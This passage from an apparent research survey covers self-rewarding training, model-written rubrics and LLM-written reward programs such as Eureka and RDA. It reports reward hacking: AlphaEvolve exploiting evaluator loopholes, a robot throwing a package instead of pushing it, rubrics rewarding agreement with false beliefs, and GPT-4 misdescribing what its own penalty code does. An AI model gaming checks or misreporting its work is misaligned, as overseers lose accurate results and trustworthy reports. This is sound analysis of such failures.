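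The proof assumes very small updates, at least three samples per vote, two answers that start close together and ahead of the rest, and a separate adjustable logit for every answer. In a real network, the logits depend on shared parameters, so lowering the third answer's logit can also lower that of one of the leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and included them in a simulation.

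The researchers tested the simulation on three models from the Qwen and Llama families, with ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge. It predicted the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, although its probabilities were not always well calibrated. The researchers also kept training on 1,792 questions where one answer had already reached 95%, and no other answer overtook it in up to 300 steps.

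Training on many questions at once made the outcome less certain. In sets of 64 questions, the answer that led at the start won 68% of the time, compared with a predicted 83% for training on each question separately. The theorem's stable majority therefore poorly describes close races in ordinary training. In practice, the result can help identify in advance the questions where a few true labels would make a difference. It does not yet extend to long solutions, and the experiments used neither a KL penalty nor the usual cap on the size of each step.

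### What the log-probability guarantee covers

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* also proves a theorem about sharpening. The reward in round $k$ is $\log\pi_k(y\mid x)$, and the reference model resets every round. With KL coefficient $\beta$, the ideal update raises each answer's probability to the power $1+1/\beta$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When $\beta=1$, it squares the probabilities before rescaling, so answers at 40%, 35% and 25% move to 46%, 36% and 18%.

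The theorem limits how often the final model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of samples each, the share of prompts on which that answer has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{T-1}}}\,\right)$$

The quantity $\kappa_0$ is large when the initial model spreads its probability over many answers. Its influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. According to the paper, this is why repeated training can succeed from a weak start when a single round fails.

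The conditions are demanding. The model must be able to represent the best policy, and $\beta$ can be at most about $1/\sqrt n$. In every round and on every prompt, the most likely answer must have a probability of at least $c$ and a lead of at least $\gamma$ in log-probability over the next one. These are probabilities of complete answers, so they are tiny for long answers. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about $7\times10^{-10}$. Unless each round then has more than a billion samples, $1/\sqrt{nc}$ stays above 1 and the bound is uninformative.

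More importantly, the theorem does not involve the true quality of the answers. A model can satisfy the guarantee by becoming certain of a wrong answer. The proof establishes only that confidence grows, although the paper describes the process as self-correction. Guaranteeing better answers would require a further assumption that the answers the model favours are usually right.

### From votes to written verdicts

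The theorem by He and colleagues explicitly excludes self-rewarding methods like that of Yuan and colleagues, because it depends on the most common answer always getting the highest reward. A prompted judge can reject the common answer and prefer a rare one, and if the rare answer is right, training can correct the model. Such correction requires a positive generation–verification gap.

The closed form still applies, since it holds for any reward. If a judge scores one answer $d$ points higher than another, an ideal update multiplies the odds of the first over the second by $e^{d/\beta}$, whether or not the judge is right. A judge that simply prefers familiar answers would therefore sharpen the model as a confidence reward does.

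The batch-level argument should also apply to prompted judges, but it is less reassuring for them than for votes. Wrong votes did little damage because the errors differed from question to question. A judge that favours long or confident answers makes the same kind of error on every question, like the length-dependent labels in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. They did not test a prompted judge, but by their account, a judge that is right more often than the majority vote could still be a worse source of reward.

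## A model that writes its own rubrics and principles

Training with rubrics breaks the quality of an answer into small questions, such as whether it warns against freezing insulin. A judge has less room to favour long answers when it answers questions like these than when it gives only an overall rating. In some recent systems, the policy writes the questions as well as the answers.

### From criteria to a reward

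Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a simple formula. If $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 when answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets only the essential and optional ones scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

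Rubrics let people see why an answer scored badly, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count this among the main reasons for using them. Rubrics also help the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues asked judges to tell good medical answers from deliberately worsened ones, rubrics made judges of every size more accurate, and the smallest judges improved most.

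The researchers also trained a 7B model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench:

| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that human experts wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

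HealthBench itself grades answers with physicians' rubrics, which probably favours this kind of training. In these runs, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall score, which worked somewhat better than adding up fixed weights. The third row matters most for self-made criteria because it shows that a model that wrote rubrics from its own knowledge did no better than a judge with a reference answer and no rubric.

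DeepSeek's self-principled critique tuning (2025) was an early step towards models that write their own criteria. It trains a judge to draft principles for each question, criticise the answers against them and then score the answers. The training rewards the judge when its scores favour the answer already known to be better. It doesn't reward the principles separately, so they only have to lead to the right verdict.

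### Writer, grader and policy

DeepSeek's judge both writes the principles and applies them, but rubric systems often split these jobs. Gunjal and colleagues used one model to write the criteria, a second to grade and a third as the policy. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) and *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also used separate models for these three roles, but had the model that writes the criteria revise them during training.

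In other work, the policy itself writes the rubrics. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics, where correct answers exist, with a method called RLCER. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does it for open-ended questions in medicine, writing and science. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the policy searches for evidence before it writes each rubric.

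| System | Who writes the criteria | Who grades | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o or o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-8B |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus | Qwen3-4B |
| RLCER | The policy | A separate frozen 4B model | Qwen3, 4B and 8B |
| EvoRubric | The policy, with a frozen copy of its starting version as a filter | GPT-OSS-120B, frozen | Qwen3, 8B and 14B |
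| Mei and colleagues, bootstrapped version | The policy, before each round | A judge model | Qwen3, 8B to 30B |

### When every answer meets a criterion

A fixed rubric provides less training signal as the policy improves. Once every sampled answer meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score in the group, which has no effect on a GRPO update. Researchers call this *saturation*. If all the criteria saturate, the question provides no training signal, even if some answers are still clearly better than others.

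DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations, adds grading criteria as it trains. Before training, GPT-4.1 uses search results to write a permanent set of criteria for each question. During training, it reads several of the agent's answers and adds criteria that reward strengths the rubric doesn't cover or penalize problems such as copying sources word for word. The system drops added criteria that give every answer the same score and keeps those whose scores vary most between answers.

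The rubric writer has information that the policy lacked when it wrote each answer, because the writer sees several attempts and everything their searches found. Shao and colleagues designed it this way to create a generation–verification gap. That gap may explain why a weak writer did so well. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, replaced both GPT models, 1,000 steps of training still added 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models. But the added criteria explain only a small part of DR Tulu's success, since training with the permanent set alone lowered the score by at most about two points.

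RARE changes less of the rubric, replacing only criteria on which every answer earned full marks. It keeps criteria that every answer fails, because they may describe something the policy hasn't learned yet. In Tian and colleagues' tests on video scripts, RARE scored 3.82 points higher than fixed rubrics when the replacement criteria targeted flaws in the current answers, and 1.98 points higher when they described desirable qualities. GPT-5.4 both wrote the replacements and scored the final test, but human readers also preferred the resulting scripts.

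An adaptation of DR Tulu's method did worse than fixed rubrics in the same experiment. Tian and colleagues argue that ranking criteria by how much their scores vary can discard useful ones. However, a rival group's adaptation is not a strong test of the original method.

Retiring a saturated criterion also has a drawback, because if it stayed in the rubric, it would matter again as soon as one answer broke it. The RARE policy largely kept meeting earlier requirements after they left the rubric. DR Tulu and EvoRubric take the more cautious approach of never removing their original criteria.

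### Criteria that go with correct answers

A policy that writes its own rubric could make the criteria easy, irrelevant or wrong. RLCER guards against this by checking whether solutions that meet a criterion tend to be correct. The policy writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and then drafts criteria for the reasoning in them. A frozen verifier checks every solution against every criterion. Let $v_k$ record which solutions meet criterion $k$, and let $z$ record which have the right final answer. The criterion counts only if

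$$\mathrm{corr}(v_k,z)>0.2$$

and the solutions don't all get the same mark on it. Here are three invented criteria for a problem that the policy solved in four attempts out of eight:

| Criterion | Correct solutions that meet it | Wrong solutions that meet it | Correlation | Counts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lists the constraints before calculating | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Uses bullet points | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 | No |
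| Restates the question | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Undefined | No |

The policy earns one-third of a point for this rubric, because one criterion in three counts, plus one point for correct formatting. Each solution earns 1 or −1 for its final answer, plus up to one point for meeting the criteria that count.

In one example, Sheng and colleagues asked the policy how many years between 2013 and 10000 consist of four consecutive digits in any order. It answered 131 instead of the correct 149. The rubric it wrote took off points for listing cases by hand instead of using a permutation formula, and the mistake was in that listing.

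Eight solutions are a small sample, so some useless criteria will pass by luck. If four solutions are right, a criterion that four random solutions meet has a 24% chance of passing. Such accidents should mostly average out over thousands of problems, but a superficial habit that regularly accompanies correct solutions would not, and the policy would learn to imitate it. The test also can't distinguish useful criteria from useless ones when all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong.

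The rubrics carried useful information. The policy improved even when the rubric score was its only direct reward, although correct answers were still used to determine which criteria counted. Random scores gave no improvement. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, adding rubrics in the full method raised the average score across seven benchmarks by 1.3 points for the 8B model and 0.9 for the 4B model. These gains are modest, and the 8B model's score on medical questions fell by 1.8 points.

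Rewarding good criteria also kept the policy's rubric score from saturating. Without that reward, the policy met its own criteria more and more often, but meeting them predicted correctness no better than before. When good criteria were rewarded, the criteria became harder to meet and better at predicting correctness, so the policy's rubric score fell while its accuracy rose.

RLCER uses no human annotation, but its policy first learned to imitate 20,000 worked solutions and 20,000 examples of rubric writing from a strong teacher model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. The verifier also learned from this teacher. Even the teacher had trouble at first proposing anything that wasn't already in the solution it was reading. The researchers fixed this by requiring rubrics on which that solution scored below the midpoint.

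### Criteria without an answer key

Most open-ended questions have no correct answer to correlate with. EvoRubric replaces it with three weaker signals. For each question, one round works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. It reads them alongside the existing criteria and drafts four sets of new criteria.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that it considers invalid.
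4. GPT-OSS-120B checks the answers against the remaining criteria.
5. GRPO updates the policy in both roles, comparing answers with answers and drafts with drafts.
6. The draft that agrees best with the others adds its criteria to a memory, which holds up to ten per question.

Let $s$ be the share of a draft's criteria that pass the screen, and $d$ the share of those that separate the answers. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the scores the draft gives the eight answers and the average scores from the other drafts. Leaving aside penalties for length and similar faults, the draft earns

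$$s\,\big(1+d+\max(\rho,0)\big)$$

If four of five criteria pass, three of those four separate the answers, and $\rho$ is 0.6, the reward is $0.8\times 2.35=1.88$. Because $s$ multiplies everything else, a draft gains little from criteria that separate the answers but fail the screen.

Agreement between the four drafts is not evidence that they are correct, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. The same policy writes all four, so they can share a mistake, as samples in a majority vote can.

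### One rubric through a revision

In one training question, a diabetic asked how to store insulin. The original rubric gave 10 points for the basic rules on refrigeration and room-temperature storage, and 7 for advice to avoid sunlight and heat. It deducted 10 for wrongly saying that insulin can be frozen or kept above 30°C.

Suppose three answers all earn the full 17 points on the original rubric, although one gives details about insulin types, another covers pens, and the third is generic. The policy compares them and drafts four new criteria. The criteria below come from Guan and colleagues, but the marks are invented.

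| New criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives storage times for different types of insulin | 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Says to roll cloudy insulin and not shake it | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| Explains how to store a pen in use | 6 | No | Yes | No |
| Refers the patient to the package insert or a pharmacist | 5 | No | Yes | No |
| Share of the 24 points | | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0 |

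EvoRubric gives new criteria half the weight of the original rubric and reserves an equal share for criteria from its memory, which is still empty. The answers score 1.27, 1.23 and 1.00. GRPO converts these scores into advantages of +0.87, +0.52 and −1.40, so training makes the generic answer less likely. If every answer later mentions rolling cloudy insulin, that criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, and EvoRubric removes it from memory.

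A fifth criterion that demanded a table would fail the screen because format has no bearing on safe storage. The fourth criterion is harder to judge because "ask a pharmacist" is similar to "consult a doctor," which the screening prompt treats as trivial advice unless the question specifically calls for it.

### What EvoRubric gained

Guan and colleagues tested the trained models on five benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an independent judge. The 8B model averaged 56.28, 3.09 points above the best baseline, and the 14B model averaged 61.13, 2.06 points above. At both sizes, the best baseline used a separate, untrained model of the same size to write new criteria during training. More than a third of the 8B model's gain came from HealthBench. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the 8B model led the strongest baseline by only 0.8 points, which is within the normal variation between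 runs.

Training the policy to write rubrics raised the 8B model's HealthBench score. Without that training, but with the screen and everything else kept, the score fell from 45.1 to 41.6. When GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics instead, the score was 42.3. Removing the reward for separating answers had a larger effect, lowering the score to 38.9, the same as with a fixed rubric.

### Auditing the criteria

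Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked the criteria that were in memory at the end of training for 20 questions. Of the 8B model's criteria, 39.1% were invalid without the screen and 5.1% with it. The examples below follow the screening prompt.

| Kind of invalid criterion | Example | Without the screen (192 criteria) | With the screen (157 criteria) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
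| Conflicts with medical facts | Rewards agreeing with a patient's false belief | 30 | 4 |
| Repeats an existing criterion | Makes the same point in more technical language | 15 | 2 |
| Demands an irrelevant style | Requires a table | 10 | 2 |
| Rewards length | Gives points for a longer answer with no added medical value | 10 | 0 |
| Impossible to check | Asks a patient to test an ointment's pH at home | 5 | 0 |
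| Trivial | Gives points for "consult a doctor" | 5 | 0 |

The model trained without the screen still scored 43.1 on HealthBench, higher than any baseline. But on LLMEval-Med it scored 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. A model can therefore score well on one benchmark even when two out of five criteria in its rubrics are wrong.

The screen slowed the build-up of invalid criteria, but their share still rose with each epoch (one pass through the training questions), from 1.1% after the first to 5.1% after the fourth. The screen's verdicts matched the annotators' about 79% of the time. Because the screen is a copy of the starting model, it also can't detect medical errors that the starting model would have judged correct.

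The criteria became more repetitive too. The share of criteria in memory that were valid, distinct from one another and absent from the original rubric fell from 89% after the first epoch to 75% after the fourth. Invalid criteria account for only four points of this fall. The rest came from valid criteria that repeated each other, whose share doubled from about 10% to 20%. This is probably because the memory rejects a new entry only if it matches an old one word for word, so paraphrases can get in.

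The annotators also compared answers to 50 medical questions without knowing which model wrote them. The table shows how often they preferred EvoRubric's answer and how often the other; the rest were ties.

| Quality | Against the same-size outside writer | Against GPT-4.1 as writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 20% to 28% | 36% to 46% |
| Factual correctness | 40% to 38% | 42% to 44% |
| Conciseness | 54% to 10% | 68% to 14% |
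| Relevance | 58% to 12% | 62% to 12% |
| Safety | 16% to 8% | 16% to 16% |
| Overall | 42% to 28% | 48% to 38% |

The advantages in conciseness and relevance are too large to be due to chance, but the overall advantage is small enough that it could be, at 21 wins to 14 in one comparison and 24 to 19 in the other. The policy learned to give shorter, more focused answers than the baselines, but the annotators did not find them clearly more accurate. This is still a better outcome than in the self-rewarding loops where answers mostly got longer.

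### Repeated rounds of rubric writing

EvoRubric revises criteria continuously within one training run, whereas Mei and colleagues worked in rounds. A model researches each question online and turns the evidence into a rubric, or list of criteria, and the policy then trains on these rubrics. GPT-5 or Gemini writes the rubrics in one version, while in the bootstrapped version the policy does, with each newly trained policy writing the rubrics for the next round.

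The averages below, for 8B models, each cover three benchmarks of research tasks or three of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Rubric writer | Research tasks | Exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 48.4 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5 | 51.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini | 51.1 | 72.0 |
| The policy, round 1 | 48.7 | 72.8 |
| The policy, round 2 | 49.0 | 71.4 |
| The policy, round 3 | 49.4 | 73.0 |

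The first round brought most of the improvement, nearly all of it on exam questions. On research tasks, the policy's own rubrics helped much less than those from stronger models. Each benchmark had at most 400 questions, so the differences between rounds could easily be due to chance. Training the starting model on only the third-round rubrics gave nearly the same result as training through all three rounds, so the earlier rounds helped mainly by changing the model that wrote the rubrics.

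The rubrics did become more specific. Only 4% contained a numerical threshold in the first round, compared with about 40% in the next two. Greater specificity can correct mistakes. One first-round rubric rewarded advice to overlap two kinds of blood thinner, against standard practice, and the second-round rubric had detailed dosing rules instead. But a specific criterion can also do more harm if it is wrong. Shan and Shao describe a system called EvoLM in which criteria changed from general advice about mathematical accuracy to statements such as "The answer is 144", which serve as an answer key that the model wrote for itself.

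To find out how long the process could continue, Mei and colleagues ran five rounds with a 30B model:

| Round | Average reward | Research tasks | Scores at or near 0 or 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 51.3 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 51.1 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 22.7 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.19 | Training collapsed | 77% |

The rewards kept rising through the fourth round, even though the policy was by then writing fluent but off-topic answers. In the fifth round, its answers to each question became nearly identical, which left GRPO with no differences to learn from.

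The researchers propose watching the last column, the share $P_n$ of extreme scores in round $n$, and stopping when

$$P_n>\max(0.15,\;2P_{n-1})$$

For the 30B model, this rule gives a warning after the third round, just before the collapse. They report that it also works for a 14B model, whose research score fell from 51.2 to 49.2 in the third round. But that model's share of extreme scores rose only from 2.6% to about 6%, below the 15% threshold, so the rule as written would have let training continue.

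## A model that writes the reward as program code

A model has to read every answer to score it against a rubric. A language model can also write the reward as a program, which then calculates scores on its own with very little compute. Most of the research has been on simulated robots, which suit this approach because they train in thousands of copies of an environment at once.

### The reward design problem

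Many robot tasks have a clear test of success that makes a poor reward. Suppose a robot hand has to turn a cube to a target orientation and gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. The hand starts with random movements, which almost never succeed, so the policy has little to learn from. Engineers therefore write a denser reward that gives credit for partial progress, such as turning the cube closer to the target. They mostly do this by trial and error.

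Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, gave the job to GPT-4. They started from a formal statement of the *reward design problem* by Singh, Lewis and Barto, which asks for the reward

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward programs and $M$ is the environment. The learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}_M$ takes a reward program and returns a policy trained on it. The *fitness function* $F$ scores how well that policy does the task.

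Training the policy maximises the reward $R$, while the search over programs maximises the fitness function $F$. A reward program is good if training on it produces a policy that scores well on $F$, even if the program itself doesn't resemble $F$. Testing this takes a full training run for every candidate.

### Eureka step by step

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the part of the environment's source code that defines what the robot can sense and do. The prompt includes general advice on writing rewards but no examples. Each round has five steps:

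1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 worked.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each working program.
3. The fitness function scores the policies, and Eureka keeps the program that produced the best one.
4. A script summarises that program's training run in text, listing the fitness score and the value of each component of the reward at regular intervals.
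5. GPT-4 reads the program and the summary, along with tips such as rescaling any component whose value barely changed, and writes 16 new programs.

A search lasts five rounds. The researchers ran five searches for each task, so they tried up to 400 programs per task.

The summary helps GPT-4 work out which part of a reward to change. When the researchers gave it only the fitness scores, the average result fell by 28.6%. Repeated revision also helped, as two rounds of 16 programs gave better results than 32 programs written in a single round.

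### A reward program and its revision

In one task, a simulated hand turns an object to a series of target orientations, and the fitness function counts consecutive successes. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, called a quaternion. GPT-4's first successful program was essentially two lines:

```python
rot_diff = abs(dot(object_rot, goal_rot) - 1) / 2
reward = exp(-20 * rot_diff)
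```

The dot product is 1 when the two quaternions are equal, so a perfect match earns a reward of 1. An object 23° from the target earns 0.82, and one 74° away earns 0.13. The formula is flawed because a quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the program gives the negative almost no reward. The policy still reached a fitness score of 9.29.

The summary showed that the rotation reward had quickly levelled off at about 0.3 while the number of successes kept rising. GPT-4 concluded that this component was mostly adequate and added a penalty, which it described as discouraging high spinning speeds:

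```python
if spin_speed > 5:
    reward = reward - exp(-10 * (spin_speed - 5))
```

The code does nearly the opposite. The penalty is 0.90 at a speed of 5.01, 0.37 at 5.1 and less than 0.0001 at 6, so it is large just above the threshold and almost zero at much higher speeds.

The fitness score nevertheless rose to 10.43. Each score came from a single training run, so the penalty may not have contributed to the gain. Eureka selects programs by their results, so it can choose one even if GPT-4's explanation of it is wrong. A person who read the explanation without checking the code would have been misled.

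### What Eureka achieved

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They reported that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in the detailed results Eureka's rewards matched or beat the expert-written ones on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other.

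The normalised score is

$$\frac{\text{Eureka}-\text{sparse}}{|\text{human}-\text{sparse}|}$$

where each term is a fitness score and "sparse" refers to a policy trained directly on the fitness function. If the sparse policy scores 2, the human-designed reward gives 6 and Eureka gives 8, the normalised score is 1.5. One drawer-opening program scored almost 12, so the researchers capped each task's score at 3 before averaging.

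The comparison was biased in both directions. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But the researchers reported the best of several searches and graded the final policies with the same fitness function that had guided the search, and both choices favored Eureka. They retrained each final reward five times, so the results don't depend on a single training run.

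Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen, which no earlier system had done. The researchers first used a Eureka reward to train the hand to turn the pen to random orientations. They then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of positions that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row, while policies that skipped either stage couldn't complete a single spin.

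In another experiment, a person replaced the automatic summary with comments in ordinary language. The task was to make a humanoid robot run, and GPT-4 wrote one program per round:

| What the person saw | What GPT-4 changed |
| --- | --- |
| The robot moved in squat jumps | Rewarded alternating legs and penalised having both feet off the ground |
| It waddled like a duck, with its torso low | Gave more weight to an upright torso and penalised a low one |
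| It hopped on one foot | Penalised uneven use of the legs, but dropped the penalty for a low torso |
| The person noticed the missing penalty | Put it back |

Twenty students then compared videos of this robot with videos of the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with human comments, although it ran a little slower. The fitness function measured only forward speed, so the automatic search did not select for safe or natural running.

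Eureka is much less self-contained than a self-rewarding loop. People wrote the fitness function for every task, and Eureka used it to select which reward programs to keep. GPT-4 wrote the rewards, but training changed only the separate networks that controlled the robots, so better policies did not improve GPT-4.

### Letting the model define success

LEARN-Opt removes the human-written fitness function from the search. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) gave GPT-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, a written description of a robot and its goal. The model wrote the reward programs and three evaluators, each with its own measure of success and rule for ranking policies. In each of five rounds, the evaluators voted on the best of eight candidates.

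The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five tasks, then graded the results with measures they had written. LEARN-Opt's best reward beat the simulator's original reward on three tasks (balancing a pole, making a four-legged robot run and opening a cabinet), but its average reward was worse than the original on all five.

Eureka's average was also worse on all five tasks, even though it used the researchers' measures throughout its search. A human-written fitness function was therefore not enough to make a typical search succeed. The 2023 results took the best of several searches with a stronger model, so they probably overstate what a single search can do.

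LEARN-Opt's best-case result also depends on the human measures, because Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures to pick the best of the ten rewards. A user who had only the model's measures might pick one of the others, and most of those were presumably disappointing, given the averages.

### Racing without a fitness function

Some goals are hard to express as a formula. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) wanted an agent for a realistic racing game to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten reward programs, a filter kept five, and the system trained a policy on each. Instead of using a fitness function, the search had GPT-4.1 compare the policies in pairs, using video and driving data, and choose a winner. One of the researchers watched the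 winner and wrote comments for the next round.

The standard to beat was GT Sophy, a superhuman agent whose reward experts had refined over a long period. The researchers counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five Sophy agents. They ran each version of the search ten times:

| Version | Valid agents | Better than Sophy |
| --- | --- | --- |
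| Five policies per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One policy per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five policies per round, a model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The second version follows the design of Text2Reward, another 2023 system, in which a person comments on each trained policy and the model then revises the reward.

GPT-4.1 chose the winners in both the first and third versions, so the gap between those versions must come from the comments. Its choices were fairly reliable. It agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 79%. With only the videos, its agreement with the experts fell to 63%. The models could usually tell which agent drove better but were much worse at explaining what to fix.

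Only one person wrote comments, so other users might get different results. The filter probably contributed little, because it predicted which rewards would do well only after about 100 comparisons, and each search collected at most 40.

### Success without following the instructions

A policy can satisfy a fitness function without doing the task the way people asked. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) measured fitness separately from how well the policy followed the instructions. In one task, a humanoid robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. The benchmark checked only whether the package arrived, and the robot trained with Eureka's reward threw the package to the target instead of pushing it.

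The Reward Design Agent, or RDA, divides the instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, GPT-5 watches videos of the policies, scores every subtask and explains what went wrong. RDA picks the winner by these scores, so its search doesn't need the benchmark's test of success.

In one round of the package task, the robot pushed the package with its torso instead of both hands. RDA revised the reward roughly like this:

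```python
both_hands = min(left_contact, right_contact)
forward_reward = forward_progress * both_hands
```

Because the code takes the minimum, the robot gets no reward for moving the package unless both hands touch it. An average would have given it half the reward for touching the package with one hand.

Lee and colleagues tested the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks:

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: followed instruction | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: followed instruction | Humanoid: success |
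| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human engineers | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the longer humanoid tasks, Eureka's policies succeeded slightly more often than RDA's but followed the instructions much less closely. In the package task, RDA's policy was already delivering the package reliably early in the search, but its instruction score was only 0.30. Further revisions raised that score to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

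GPT-4.1, not people, scored how well instructions were followed. RDA had chosen its rewards using another OpenAI model's judgments, and the two models may make similar errors, so the scores could exaggerate RDA's advantage. However, the difference between throwing a package and pushing it is clearly visible in the videos.

Lee and colleagues also describe an earlier, simpler remedy used in DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up designed to move policies from simulation to real robots. Its prompt includes a request for safe behaviour, which makes the resulting rewards harder to exploit.

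The same problem arises when language models search for programs outside robotics. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, models repeatedly revise programs to raise the score from an automatic evaluator. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied it to dozens of mathematical problems and reported that in early experiments it commonly found loopholes in the evaluators instead of real solutions. One cause was that the evaluator checked a condition only at certain points when it had to hold everywhere.

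For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The function $-\sin^2(10\pi x)$ passes because it is zero at all eleven points, although it is negative everywhere between them. The more programs a search tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a gap like this.

### How generated rewards fail

Reward programs can also go wrong even when the fitness function is sound. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid worlds, where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They identified three kinds of failure:

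| Failure | What happens | How common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward flooding | Small payments at every step outweigh the reward for finishing | Recurring |
| Misreading the environment | The program uses the wrong number for an action or reads data that doesn't exist | Recurring |
| Weak shaping | The bonuses are too small to guide learning | Rare |

In one case of flooding, the program gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. Fifty steps therefore earned one point, as much as the environment's maximum reward for reaching the goal. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

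There is a standard way to prevent this. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding a bonus of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ doesn't change which policy is best. Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after a step, $\Phi$ is any score for how promising a situation is, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. Over a route of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

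$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate terms cancel. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, a short loop back to the starting point earns almost no reward. Wang and colleagues didn't require the model to write rewards in this form, so their programs had no such protection.

They tried to repair bad rewards by showing the model how a short training run had gone. Each version below gave the model more help than the one before, and the figures are the agents' success rates:

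| Reward | Key and door | Key in a corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the environment's own | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One program, no revision | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised using success rates and rewards | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a list of common failures | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus an automatic diagnosis | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Written by a person | 100% | 29.2% |

The list of common failures seems to have helped more than the diagnosis, whose added benefit could be due to chance. The automatic warning for reward hacking may have done harm. It appeared when the reward was high and the success rate was low, which can also happen early in useful training. In a small test on the corridor task, turning the warning off raised success from 71% to 100%.

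The researchers then gave the model the list and a full description of the environment from the start. In six comparisons across three models and two tasks, revision no longer had a clear advantage over a single attempt. The full description also eliminated the errors in reading the environment, at least those that an automatic code check could find.

On the key-and-door task, differences between programs accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, although the estimate was imprecise. This helps explain why the average LEARN-Opt search did so much worse than the best one. It also helps explain why Eureka tries so many programs, which is useful only if there is a way to identify the good ones.

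### Reward code for training a language model

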